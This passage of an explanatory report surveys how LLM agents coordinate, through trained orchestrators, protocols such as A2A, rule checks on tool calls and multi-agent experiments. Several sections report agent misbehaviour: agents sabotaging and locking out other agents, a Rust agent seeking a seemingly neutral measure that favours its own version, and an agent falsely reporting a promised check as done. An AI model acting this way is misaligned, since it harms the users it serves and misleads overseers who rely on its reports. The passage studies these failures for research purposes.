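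The next day the customer places the order, and the firm asks for the address again. The same instruction now supports sending it, because the driver cannot deliver without it. A filter that blocked every address would have protected the customer on the first day but prevented the delivery on the second.

A classical designer could handle both days with a norm that permits disclosure to the carrier after an order. If the firm then asks for a photograph of the staircase to see whether the table will fit, that norm doesn't cover the request, even though the photograph might show family pictures or a burglar alarm. An agent that understands why people keep addresses private has a good chance of realising that it should crop the photograph.

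Constitutional AI would use the request and the revised reply as a training example, so that the model learns to give the better reply without revising first. Checking every message at run time requires at least one extra model call, and the check can use only information the agent already has. If a thief writes in the firm's name on the second day, the request reads exactly like a genuine one. The agent can't detect the thief by reflecting on the instruction, but it might by checking the order record and the sender's credentials.

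### Why rulebooks stay incomplete

The staircase is an example of a general problem. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every situation that might arise, and practically all contracts are incomplete. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the customer has paid and whether they are at home, combine into 1,024 situations. Few of these are worth writing a clause for, and the parties won't foresee every circumstance.

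Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI in 2018. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Shared norms, and courts if necessary, supply the missing terms for the worker, but not for a robot rewarded only for moving boxes. Anthropic gives the example of the request "buy me new shoes", which implies a size, a budget and a delivery deadline.

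Supporters of language-based coordination think that language models can supply much of what formal rules leave out. An agent that knows what people usually mean by "a reasonable time" needs no counts-as rule for emergencies, and two agents that both understand English need no shared ontology. Designers would still write rules, but shorter ones, each with its purpose stated.

This works less well when the agents have different owners. A shop's agent and a supplier's agent may both understand what "prompt delivery" usually means, yet each may choose the reading that suits its owner. People take such disputes to a neutral court. Agents can also ignore the implied terms. Anthropic warns that they may pursue a literal reading of a request at the expense of everything else the user cares about.

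### Training agents to cooperate

In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025), the research organisation Epoch AI argued that hand-written roles would soon become unnecessary. Users once improved answers by adding "let's think step by step" to their prompts, until developers trained models to reason without the phrase. Epoch AI expected the same to happen with coordination. Models would learn by trial and error when to create sub-agents, how to split a task and how to handle conflicts, because an agent in the middle of a task knows more about it than the person who wrote the prompt. Epoch AI thought laboratories might announce such training within a year or two.

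Moonshot AI did so five months later. Its account of the project begins with an employee who was writing a program to collect news about shares. About a hundred lines into a series of if-else statements, she realised she was building a multi-agent system by hand, and wondered why the model couldn't design one itself. The resulting model, Kimi K2.5, could direct up to 100 sub-agents.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed. If all of them had learned at once, it would have been hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from a bad plan or from one careless sub-agent. The reward had three parts:

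reward = *a* × (sub-agents created) + *b* × (subtasks finished) + quality of the final result.

Without the first part, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. But the first part alone could reward it for creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced *a* and *b* to zero, so that by the end only the result affected the reward.

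Moonshot also limited time, which it measured by adding the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent in each batch. If the orchestrator takes one step to create three sub-agents, and they take 5, 5 and 20 steps, the batch counts as 21 steps. If each sub-agent takes 10 steps instead, the same work counts as 11. The orchestrator therefore benefits from balancing the load, and adding a sub-agent helps only if it shortens the longest job.

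The swarm's benefit depends on the baseline. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* reports a score of 60.6 for the model alone and 78.4 for the swarm. A single agent that managed its limited memory better scored 74.9, so most of the improvement did not require a team. The gain in speed is larger, about 4.5 times according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, which also reports that later versions direct up to 300 sub-agents without predefined roles.

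Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, trained a small model called the Conductor to coordinate larger models from several other companies. The Conductor writes their instructions and controls which of them receive each other's outputs. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) reports better results on reasoning tests than any of those models achieved alone. Sakana AI found that the Conductor sends a simple factual question to one model but assigns planning, coding and checking roles for a hard programming problem.

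In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic had described how their coding products run agents in parallel, but had not disclosed whether they trained models to coordinate. Zhang collected 84 works up to May 2026 and found no method in them for training an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

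In July 2026 OpenAI added a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. *GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this raised the BrowseComp score from 90.4 to 92.2 per cent, and doesn't describe any training for teamwork. By September the company was running far larger groups. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, and returned a solution after 88 hours.

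In all these cases one company runs the whole team and can reward it for a shared result. Epoch AI considered the future much less certain for agents from different laboratories with competing interests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

### Good behaviour without a guarantee

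Critics object that none of these methods guarantees that agents will follow a norm. A model checker can prove that a formal protocol never allows a collision, but training can only make violations less likely. If agents wrongly reveal personal information in one message out of 10,000, a company whose agents send 100,000 messages a day should expect ten leaks a day. A model that leaked a tenth as often would still leak about once a day.

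Supporters reply that the rate is falling quickly. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions about the same software. Agents running its Mythos 5 model reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs. With two older models, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. But Anthropic also found that its more capable models were not always more cooperative, and concluded that good coordination does not simply follow from intelligence, or from each agent behaving well on its own.

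Supporters also point out that written rules fail, often without anyone noticing. The agents would have obeyed the ban on sending addresses while the customer waited for a table. A rival can search a rulebook for loopholes just as it can search for wording that misleads a model.

The reply is less convincing about repairs. An operator who finds a loophole in a formal rule can change the rule and run the model checker again. A new line in a prompt may have effects elsewhere, and Anthropic's engineers found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably alter how its sub-agents behaved. They also added ordinary code that saves the agents' progress at regular points and retries failed steps, rather than relying on the models' judgement alone.

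## Language-model agents under explicit rules

The ordinary code around a model can save an agent's progress and also control which messages the agent may send and which actions it may take. Supporters of a combined approach would let the language model interpret requests and make plans, but keep protocols, permissions and enforcement explicit and outside the model.

*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2026) proposes starting with a classical agent and using a language model for specific parts. The model would handle the practical details of a complex action, and the agent would check the result. For example, a classical agent might set the dates and price limit for a flight, have the model navigate the airline's website, and check the booking against its limits before paying.

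Dignum and Dignum's main argument is that a classical agent that doesn't know what to do can stop and ask, while a language model nearly always produces something. In one of their examples, an agent can't get an appointment with the right person, so it books one with somebody else. Other agents may act on such a mistake before anyone notices, and someone then has to trace and undo every step that followed. Dignum and Dignum therefore think that a bad action is in some sense worse than no action. They support this with arguments rather than experiments. For instance, they write that models often cope badly with combinations of numerical limits in a prompt, but they give no figures, and newer models may do better.

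Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, make a related argument about agents from many makers. They compare training an agent to teaching a person to drive. Lessons help, but roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They call the AI equivalent "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with each other and the rest of the world.

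| Function | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Attribution** | Linking an agent to a person or company, as a number plate does for a car; certifying which tools it can use |
| **Interaction** | Message protocols; devices that enforce commitments; controls that let a person step in |
| **Response** | Reporting incidents; undoing an agent's actions |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm is less mature than the rest.

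### A classical skeleton inside the agent

NatBDI, which Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024) describe in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, is a BDI agent whose beliefs and plans are English sentences. A plan for a hospital robot could look like this:

```
IF your task is to recharge
CONSIDERING you are on the third floor
  AND the charger is free
THEN:
  drive to the charger,
  plug in
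```

The language model only judges whether a belief implies a condition. For example, "nobody is using the charger" implies "the charger is free", although the words differ. A plan qualifies if each of its conditions follows from at least one belief. Ordinary code then selects a plan, carries out its steps and tracks any subgoals. If no plan qualifies, the agent falls back on a policy learned by trial and error.

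Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI in a text-based simulation of school science. In the harder of two tasks, melting a substance, the learned policy scored 0.03 out of 1 alone and 0.67 with 13 plans added. In the easier task, finding a non-living thing, 30 plans raised the score from 0.66 to 0.98. The researchers based these plans on worked solutions that came with the simulation, so the gains mostly reflect the value of good instructions. When a stove was broken and no plan covered this, the agent could use only its weak learned policy. The melting score fell to 0.23 with the same 13 plans but a model about a sixteenth of the size, so the quality of the model's judgements also mattered.

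When a BDI agent lacks a plan it needs, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a new one within limits that the framework sets.

Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025), in *ChatBDI*, use the model only for conversation. Their motto is "think BDI, talk LLM". A person types a sentence, and an interpreter turns it into a KQML message in three steps:

1. It compares the sentence with the agent's own beliefs and plans, and picks the closest match. If nothing is close enough, it tells the person that it didn't understand.
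2. The model identifies the speech act, such as telling or asking.
3. The model fills in the content. An offer of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December might become `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`.

The BDI agent decides what to do with the message, and the language model translates the agent's reply into ordinary language. In an auction, a person could bid against software agents without any change to the auctioneer's program.

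The translation into KQML is the weak point. *Let Me Talk to You!*, a fuller paper by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, reports that the first step found the right match 83 per cent of the time. The models identified the speech act correctly in 64 per cent of cases, produced exactly the right content in 25 per cent, and got both right in 17.5 per cent. These figures are averages for small models running on a laptop, and the best model identified more than 90 per cent of speech acts. Some content errors involved only capital letters or quotation marks, which ordinary code could correct. Other errors were more serious, such as treating a question containing the word "tell" as a statement, which can lead a BDI agent to do the wrong thing even if its reasoning is sound.

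### Standard connections between agents

Agents that understand each other's messages still need a way to find each other, hand over work and follow its progress. Two standards now cover much of this. Anthropic introduced one of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. A tool's provider publishes the tool's name, description and inputs, and any agent that supports MCP can then call it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* dates the latest version to 28 July 2026. This version is stateless, meaning that a server doesn't have to keep information from earlier requests, so a busy service can spread requests over many machines.

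The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), its maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and in August the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. More than 150 organisations support the protocol. The second part of the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, from September 2026, still describes version 1.0.

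A2A defines four main objects. Suppose a furniture shop's agent wants a quote for moving a table.

| Object | In the example |
|---|---|
| **Agent card** | A file at a fixed web address that lists the delivery firm's skills, how to reach its agent and how to log in |
| **Message** | "How much to move a dining table across town on Friday?" |
| **Task** | The job of preparing the quote, with its own number, history and current state |
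| **Artifact** | The finished quote |

The task starts as "submitted", then becomes "working", and may pause until the shop supplies more information or logs in. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If the shop's agent sends another message to a finished task, that agent gets a specific error. The shop never learns which model or tools the delivery firm uses, because A2A treats the other agent as opaque.

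This is less than FIPA-ACL tried to standardise.

| | FIPA-ACL | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Speech act** | Compulsory label, such as *request* | No field for it |
| **Content** | Can name a formal language | Text, files, web links or structured data |
| **Vocabulary** | Can name an ontology | Skills described in ordinary language |
| **Order of replies** | Can name a protocol, such as the contract net | One life cycle for every task |
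| **Deadline** | Optional field | No field for it |

The missing speech act matters when the firm answers "480 euros", which could be a binding offer or a rough estimate. A2A gives the shop's agent no standard way to tell which. In an example from Dignum and Dignum, someone wants to avoid a visitor, so their agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it already knows, because asking the visitor and explaining who wanted to know would be awkward. Classical languages have different messages for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me", but an A2A agent has to put the difference into words and rely on the other agent to understand it.

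FIPA's definitions depended on an agent's private beliefs, whereas anyone with access to the log can check the state of an A2A task. However, A2A does not define public commitments of the kind Singh proposed. It also has gaps in areas that FIPA's designers thought less about. The data company Eon used A2A for three of its agents and would choose it again, but reported in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's sources for a second person to check the answer.

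Agora, which Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets agents design their own formats. Suppose the shop and the delivery firm exchange quotes every day. At first their models write to each other in ordinary language. Once these exchanges become routine, the models agree on a short document that specifies the fields and the order of messages, and each writes code for its own side. Later quotes go through this code without a model, which makes them cheaper and more predictable. If a message doesn't fit the format, such as a request to move a piano through a window, the agents return to ordinary language. No committee has to foresee every topic, but the two models may still interpret the document differently and write code that doesn't quite match.

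Chan and colleagues point out that a communication protocol is useful only if both sides adopt it. A company that wants to control its own agents doesn't have to wait for anyone else.

### Checking each action before it happens

The program that carries out an LLM agent's tool calls can check each call before running it. This enforces rules by prevention, much as governors do in electronic institutions.

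*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger (usually an action the agent is about to take), a list of conditions, and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out some other action or have the model reconsider. In their example, an agent can transfer money to the user's family freely but has to ask before paying anyone else.

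The researchers tested the rules on three kinds of agent. In the first test, they gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions. In two categories, the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. Outside those categories, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs it tried to run, or 91 per cent. Of the 31 they missed, 22 involved side channels, in which a program leaks secrets through clues such as how long it takes to run. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run.

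The second agent, which did household tasks, carried out up to 79 per cent of the hazardous instructions without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent with the rules. For self-driving cars, the rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios. Each check took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical programming task.

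These results are probably better than a company should expect in practice, because Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the rules using descriptions of the risks in the tests. The results show that a check works well when the person writing it knows what to look for.

### One refund rule in three forms

Suppose a shop has a customer service agent and a policy that refunds above 100 euros need a manager's approval. The simplest option is to put the policy in the system prompt. The agent can then explain it to customers, and may notice when someone splits a claim of 180 euros into two claims of 90 to avoid needing approval. But nothing stops the agent from breaking the policy by mistake, for example by believing a customer who writes "your manager already approved this on the phone".

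The shop can also write the policy as a norm, using F for "forbidden":

(amount > 100 ∧ ¬approved) → F *pay*

Writing the rule as a formula removes some of the ambiguity, since a refund of exactly 100 euros now needs no approval. The shop can add a fallback norm that requires the agent to report any unapproved payment the same day. A program can test the two norms for conflicts and search the payment log for violations. But the formula does not by itself stop a payment, and by the time a monitor finds the violation, the customer may have spent the money. The formula also leaves "approved" undefined. If a manager approves 150 euros and the agent pays 180, one program might count that as approved and another might not.

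In AgentSpec's notation, a check on the tool call could look like this:

```
rule @approve_large_refund
trigger
  IssueRefund
check
  amount_greater_than(100)
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

When the agent tries to issue a refund, the program reads the amount from the call. If it is above 100, the program pauses and asks a person. A persuasive customer can't talk the agent past this check, because the program ignores the conversation. It can still fail in several ways:

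- **The wrong person approves.** In a customer service chat, the "user" may be the customer. The shop has to send the question to a manager instead.
- **The agent splits the payment.** Two refunds of 90 euros both pass. The condition should add up all refunds on the same order.
- **Two agents pay at once.** One agent handles the customer's chat and another their email. Each sees that the shop has refunded nothing so far and pays 70 euros, for a total of 140. The shop needs a lock so that only one agent at a time can check the total and pay.
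- **The agent uses another tool.** A 180-euro voucher doesn't trigger a rule about refunds. Every tool that can give away money needs a check.

The shop could sensibly use the prompt and the check together. The model would handle the conversation and spot suspicious claims, and the check would limit the damage when the model missed one. The shop could still use the norm as a precise statement of the policy and test the code against it.

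### Turning policies into rules

A company may have hundreds of policies, and writing a rule by hand to enforce each one takes time. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules instead. They gave it a description of each agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. For every agent except the cars, they also gave it examples of risky cases.

| Agent | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
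|---|---|---|
| **Programming** | Flagged over 90 per cent of risky code | Flagged 87 per cent |
| **Household** | Prevented every hazard | Precision 96 per cent, recall 71 per cent |
| **Self-driving car** | Prevented violations in 8 of 8 scenarios | Prevented them in 5 of 8 |

By the usual definitions, the household agent's figures mean that 96 per cent of the actions the rules blocked were hazardous and that the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazards. However, the paper also reports that the rules stopped 96 per cent of the hazards. That contradicts the 29 per cent miss rate, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

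Some of the rules o1 wrote were too narrow. When the examples mentioned certain sensitive files, its rule protected those files but not similar ones. Its speed limit for fog and rain applied only to the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. For example, o1 turned a vague instruction to avoid pouring liquids where this would be unsafe into a ban on all pouring, so the agent couldn't water a plant. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but even a better model can't determine what a company meant by a vague policy. Wang, Poskitt and Sun recommend more precise requirements.

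A wrong rule can do more damage than a single wrong answer, because the program applies it every time. But a wrong rule is also easier to find and fix. For example, a shop can run a proposed refund rule on last year's refunds, look at the cases where the results differ from managers' decisions, and correct the rule before it affects any customers.

### What a check misses and what it costs

Critics object that a check can cover only what someone has formalised. The refund rule can test the amount, but it can't test whether the customer deserves the money or whether the agent was rude to them. Supporters can reply that a rule can leave those judgements to a person by requiring human review of every large refund. But a manager who gets 200 requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

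A strict check also prevents violations that everyone would accept. Dignum and Dignum give the example of a man who speeds to hospital because his partner is about to give birth. They argue that norms matter most when people decide to break them, and that treating norms as simple constraints misses this. A shop might therefore block large refunds outright but let its agent break a response-time rule if the agent records the reason.

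Checks also make agents less useful. In the household tests, the agent completed about 4 fewer safe tasks in every 100. Real requests are mostly harmless, so this loss would matter more in real use than in a test full of hazardous instructions. If one request in 1,000 were hazardous, the agent would complete about 44 fewer safe tasks for each hazardous request the rules guarded against. That could be worthwhile to prevent a fire, but probably not to prevent a spilled drink.

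Mistakes do less harm when a company can undo them. If a shop can cancel a voucher before the customer uses it, it can let its agent issue vouchers without advance checks and review them at the end of the day. Bank transfers are hard to recover, so the shop has more reason to check them before they go out.

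## Can agents coordinate shared work by talking?

Checking each tool call can stop a bad refund, but it doesn't coordinate the work of several agents. Supporters of explicit protocols predict that agents who only talk will duplicate work, conflict over shared resources and break promises, and that larger groups will do worse. Supporters of language-based coordination predict that capable models will solve these problems themselves and improve with each generation. Those who would combine the two expect that models will handle questions of meaning but will need a fixed rule wherever agents compete for something only one can use at a time.

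### Up to 80 agents building one game

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a browser. Each swarm had 12 hours. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it.

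Anthropic tried three prompts. One told the agents to form teams and work together. Another prescribed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a steep learning curve.

This is only weak evidence against hierarchy. The chief executive's authority existed only in the prompts, so nothing stopped other agents from ignoring its assignments. Anthropic also averaged its two main measures over the three prompts, which would hide any effect the chief executive had on those measures.

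One measure was the share of pull requests that the swarm merged. The other was code sharing, or how much agents worked on files that others had also written. It weights the others' share of each file by the agent's own share. If an agent wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another, and others wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A small edit to somebody else's file therefore hardly raises the score.

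| Claude models | Merged changes | Shared files |
|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6** | A small share, falling steeply as swarms grew | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| **Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview** | Most | Agents kept almost entirely to their own files |
| **Sonnet 5** | Most | Relatively high sharing |

With 80 agents, the two oldest models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The next models avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5, the newest, shared files and still merged most of its changes. This supports the prediction that models will improve, although the merged changes may not have made the game better.

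### Pairs of programmers

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment, shows more clearly why agents' changes fail to fit together. It tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on real open-source software. In each task, the two agents had to add different but compatible features to the same program, which usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two versions and tested both features.

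Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Messages between the agents did not significantly change the success rate, even though some agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication.

Talking did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two agents edit the same lines differently. Pairs that shared a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 51.5 per cent for the others. Pairs that named exact files and lines also had fewer conflicts. But in one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines without discussing what values their code should use, and their changes merged cleanly but the program failed.

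Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42 per cent):** One agent explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- **Commitment (32 per cent):** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it was done, but the merged code had no such check.
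- **Communication (26 per cent):** Agents left questions unanswered or didn't share what the other needed.

The broken promises resemble the problem that Munindar Singh wanted public commitments to solve, because an agent working on a separate copy could not see whether its partner had done what it promised. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents exchange evidence, such as the exact definition of a function, and run a joint check before declaring the work finished.

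On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Some decline would be normal if each extra agent brought an extra feature. If each feature worked 83 per cent of the time, all of them would work in about 69 per cent of cases with two features, 57 with three and 47 with four. The observed success rates for three and four agents were lower than this, which suggests that the larger groups also coordinated less well.

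All the models in this test date from 2025, and Anthropic's results suggest that newer ones would have fewer conflicts. There is still little research on how several agents behave when changing the same code at once, which *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) calls a critical gap in the literature. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) separates changes that only appear to overlap from those that fail when run together, a distinction that counts of merge conflicts don't capture.

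### Identical agents make identical choices

Copies of one model often make the same choice in situations where people often choose differently. In one case, 18 of 30 agents gave their code the same name. When Anthropic asked a swarm to have each agent build something impressive, over half the agents built one of two kinds of program. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

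Identical choices make some coordination problems impossible to solve. Suppose two robots reach a doorway, and each can go or wait. If each tosses a coin to decide, there is a 50% chance that exactly one goes, so they need two attempts on average. If they always choose alike, they collide or wait forever. Language models are rarely this similar because their answers usually have some randomness, but a tie can last longer when their choices are more alike.

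Similarity also changes how failures are distributed. If 100 agents each have an independent 5 per cent chance of making a certain mistake, about five make it at a time, and the other 95 can carry on. If the agents always act alike, the average is still five, but 5 per cent of the time all 100 make the mistake together and none can carry on.

Anthropic saw a collapse of this kind when agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot about 30 times a second, a strategy that makes sense for one agent but fails if every agent adopts it. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

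That experiment shows what happens without coordination, but not how well talking works, because the agents had no forum. Anthropic suggests that a forum might let agents agree on good practice, depending on their prompts and the model's tendency to collaborate. A classical designer would have the system accept one request per agent per minute, or issue numbered tickets. Either method would work even if some agents never read the forum.

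Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly in real use, where they have different histories and run on different models. Companies that use copies of the same model for similar jobs would still face the risk of uniform behaviour.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Talking should be most useful when each agent knows something the others don't. Suppose four agents are choosing between two buildings. All four know the same three advantages of building A, and each also knows a different advantage of building B. Each agent starts out favouring A by three advantages to one, even though together they know four advantages of B and only three of A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

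Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 runs per model. The agents discussed each problem and then voted. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of runs, worse than tossing a coin, because the evidence they shared favoured the wrong option. With Mythos 5, they were right about 85 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty was in sharing and using the facts, as it is for human groups.

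Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would help here, but it would also make them easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Making agents more or less trusting in general can't fix both problems. Human institutions use reputation and cross-examination to decide whom to believe in a particular case.

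Agents may also have a reason not to share. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, designed a game in which an agent can earn a reward of 0.35 from its own work, or give that up and pay a fee to discover a danger that threatens another agent's decision. In one version, a successful warning is worth a fixed amount to the team, and the experimenter decides what share of it goes to the agent that paid. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should look up the danger if

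its share > 0.35 + fee.

With a fee of 0.10, an agent gains from paying only if its share exceeds 45 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was slightly below this threshold and always paid when it was slightly above it. Fable 5 paid in 98 per cent of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. As with the courier robots, scoring the agents on their combined result would remove the problem, but only if they have the same owner.

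### Instructions that cannot all be carried out

In the experiment that produced truces in 98 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic watched 120 groups per model for four hours each. With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began protecting their own versions and sabotaging the rest.

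In groups that reached a truce, the agents had generally recognised that the others simply had different instructions. They apologised, undid the damage and asked for a person to step in. In some groups running Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, agents first settled the conflict by force and then reversed what they had done. A count of truces therefore leaves out the harm agents did before reaching them, which might matter more than the apology in a working business.

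Several Mythos 5 groups held a contest to see which version ran best. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but would probably favor its own version. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. This was more peaceful than fighting, but no user had agreed to let a contest decide.

An explicit lock on the program would have prevented the fight, but whichever agent claimed it first would have won. Only the program's owner could say which language they wanted. Stopping to ask the owner was the best option with or without a lock, and a designer could require agents to do this whenever their instructions for the same resource conflict.

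### Sorting the failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to classify what goes wrong. They studied 150 records of agents at work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Human annotators applied the categories consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The full dataset covers more than 1,600 records from seven popular frameworks.

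The categories are useful because they suggest different repairs. Better conversation might help with misalignment between agents, but it won't supply a missing test of the final result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links some of these failures to how designers arrange the agents. In one case, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

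A study that classifies only failures also can't show that poor communication caused them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, builds its categories from discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Agents may make many of the same mistakes in discussions that reach the right answer.

### One agent or several at the same cost

A team usually does more work than a single agent, so a higher score doesn't prove that it coordinated well. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of coordination from that of extra work by giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents.

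There were four kinds of team. Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Decentralised agents debated as equals. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, and hybrid teams added some direct conversation between the other agents. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
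|---|---|---|---|
| **Web research** | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| **Command-line work** | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| **Financial analysis** | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| **Fixing software** | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| **Planning in Minecraft** | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |
| **Office tasks** | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |

On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent, but results varied greatly between tasks. Financial analysis splits naturally into parts, so one agent can read company filings while others follow the news and examine operations, and an orchestrator combines the results. In Minecraft, crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. The teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which used up steps without helping.

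Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds in more than about 45 per cent of tasks, because there is less room to improve and coordination still adds overhead. The table fits this estimate only loosely, since the best team also improved on the single agent's 62.9 per cent success rate in office tasks. Their statistical model identified the best arrangement in 87 per cent of cases not used to fit it, but explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in success, so it is more useful for choosing between arrangements than for predicting a score. The match in computing budgets is also only approximate, because they report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent.

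If the 45 per cent figure holds for newer models, today's tasks will need teams less often as models improve. But models will also be used for harder tasks, where a single agent succeeds less often and a team may again be worthwhile.

The right team size depends on token use as well as success. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that software teams used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, and more per agent beyond that. Total use kept rising with team size, so eight agents still used more tokens than four.

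Teams also differ in how well their models cooperate. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open models in six economic games. In one game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and receive

2 × (lowest effort in the group) − own effort.

If all choose 10, each gets 10. If one chooses 0, it gets 0 and the other nine lose 10 each, so high effort makes sense only for an agent that expects the same from everyone else. Models that chose higher effort in this game also wrote more accurate reports when they worked in teams to analyse scientific data on a shared budget. The link remained after Kumar and colleagues controlled for other factors, including general ability. The games could therefore be a cheap way to screen models before putting them in a team, although the study tested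 no model larger than 70 billion parameters and did not include the strongest commercial models.

### Talking or following a rule

Few experiments compare conversation with an explicit rule on the same task. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) does so using the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle about deadlock. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, they deadlock, and nobody can eat because each is waiting for a fork that a neighbour holds.

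The table shows what happened when five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash acted simultaneously.

| Set-up | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 90% | 0.15 |
| **One round of messages before each action** | 87% | 0.14 |
| **Three rounds** | 0% | 0.56 |
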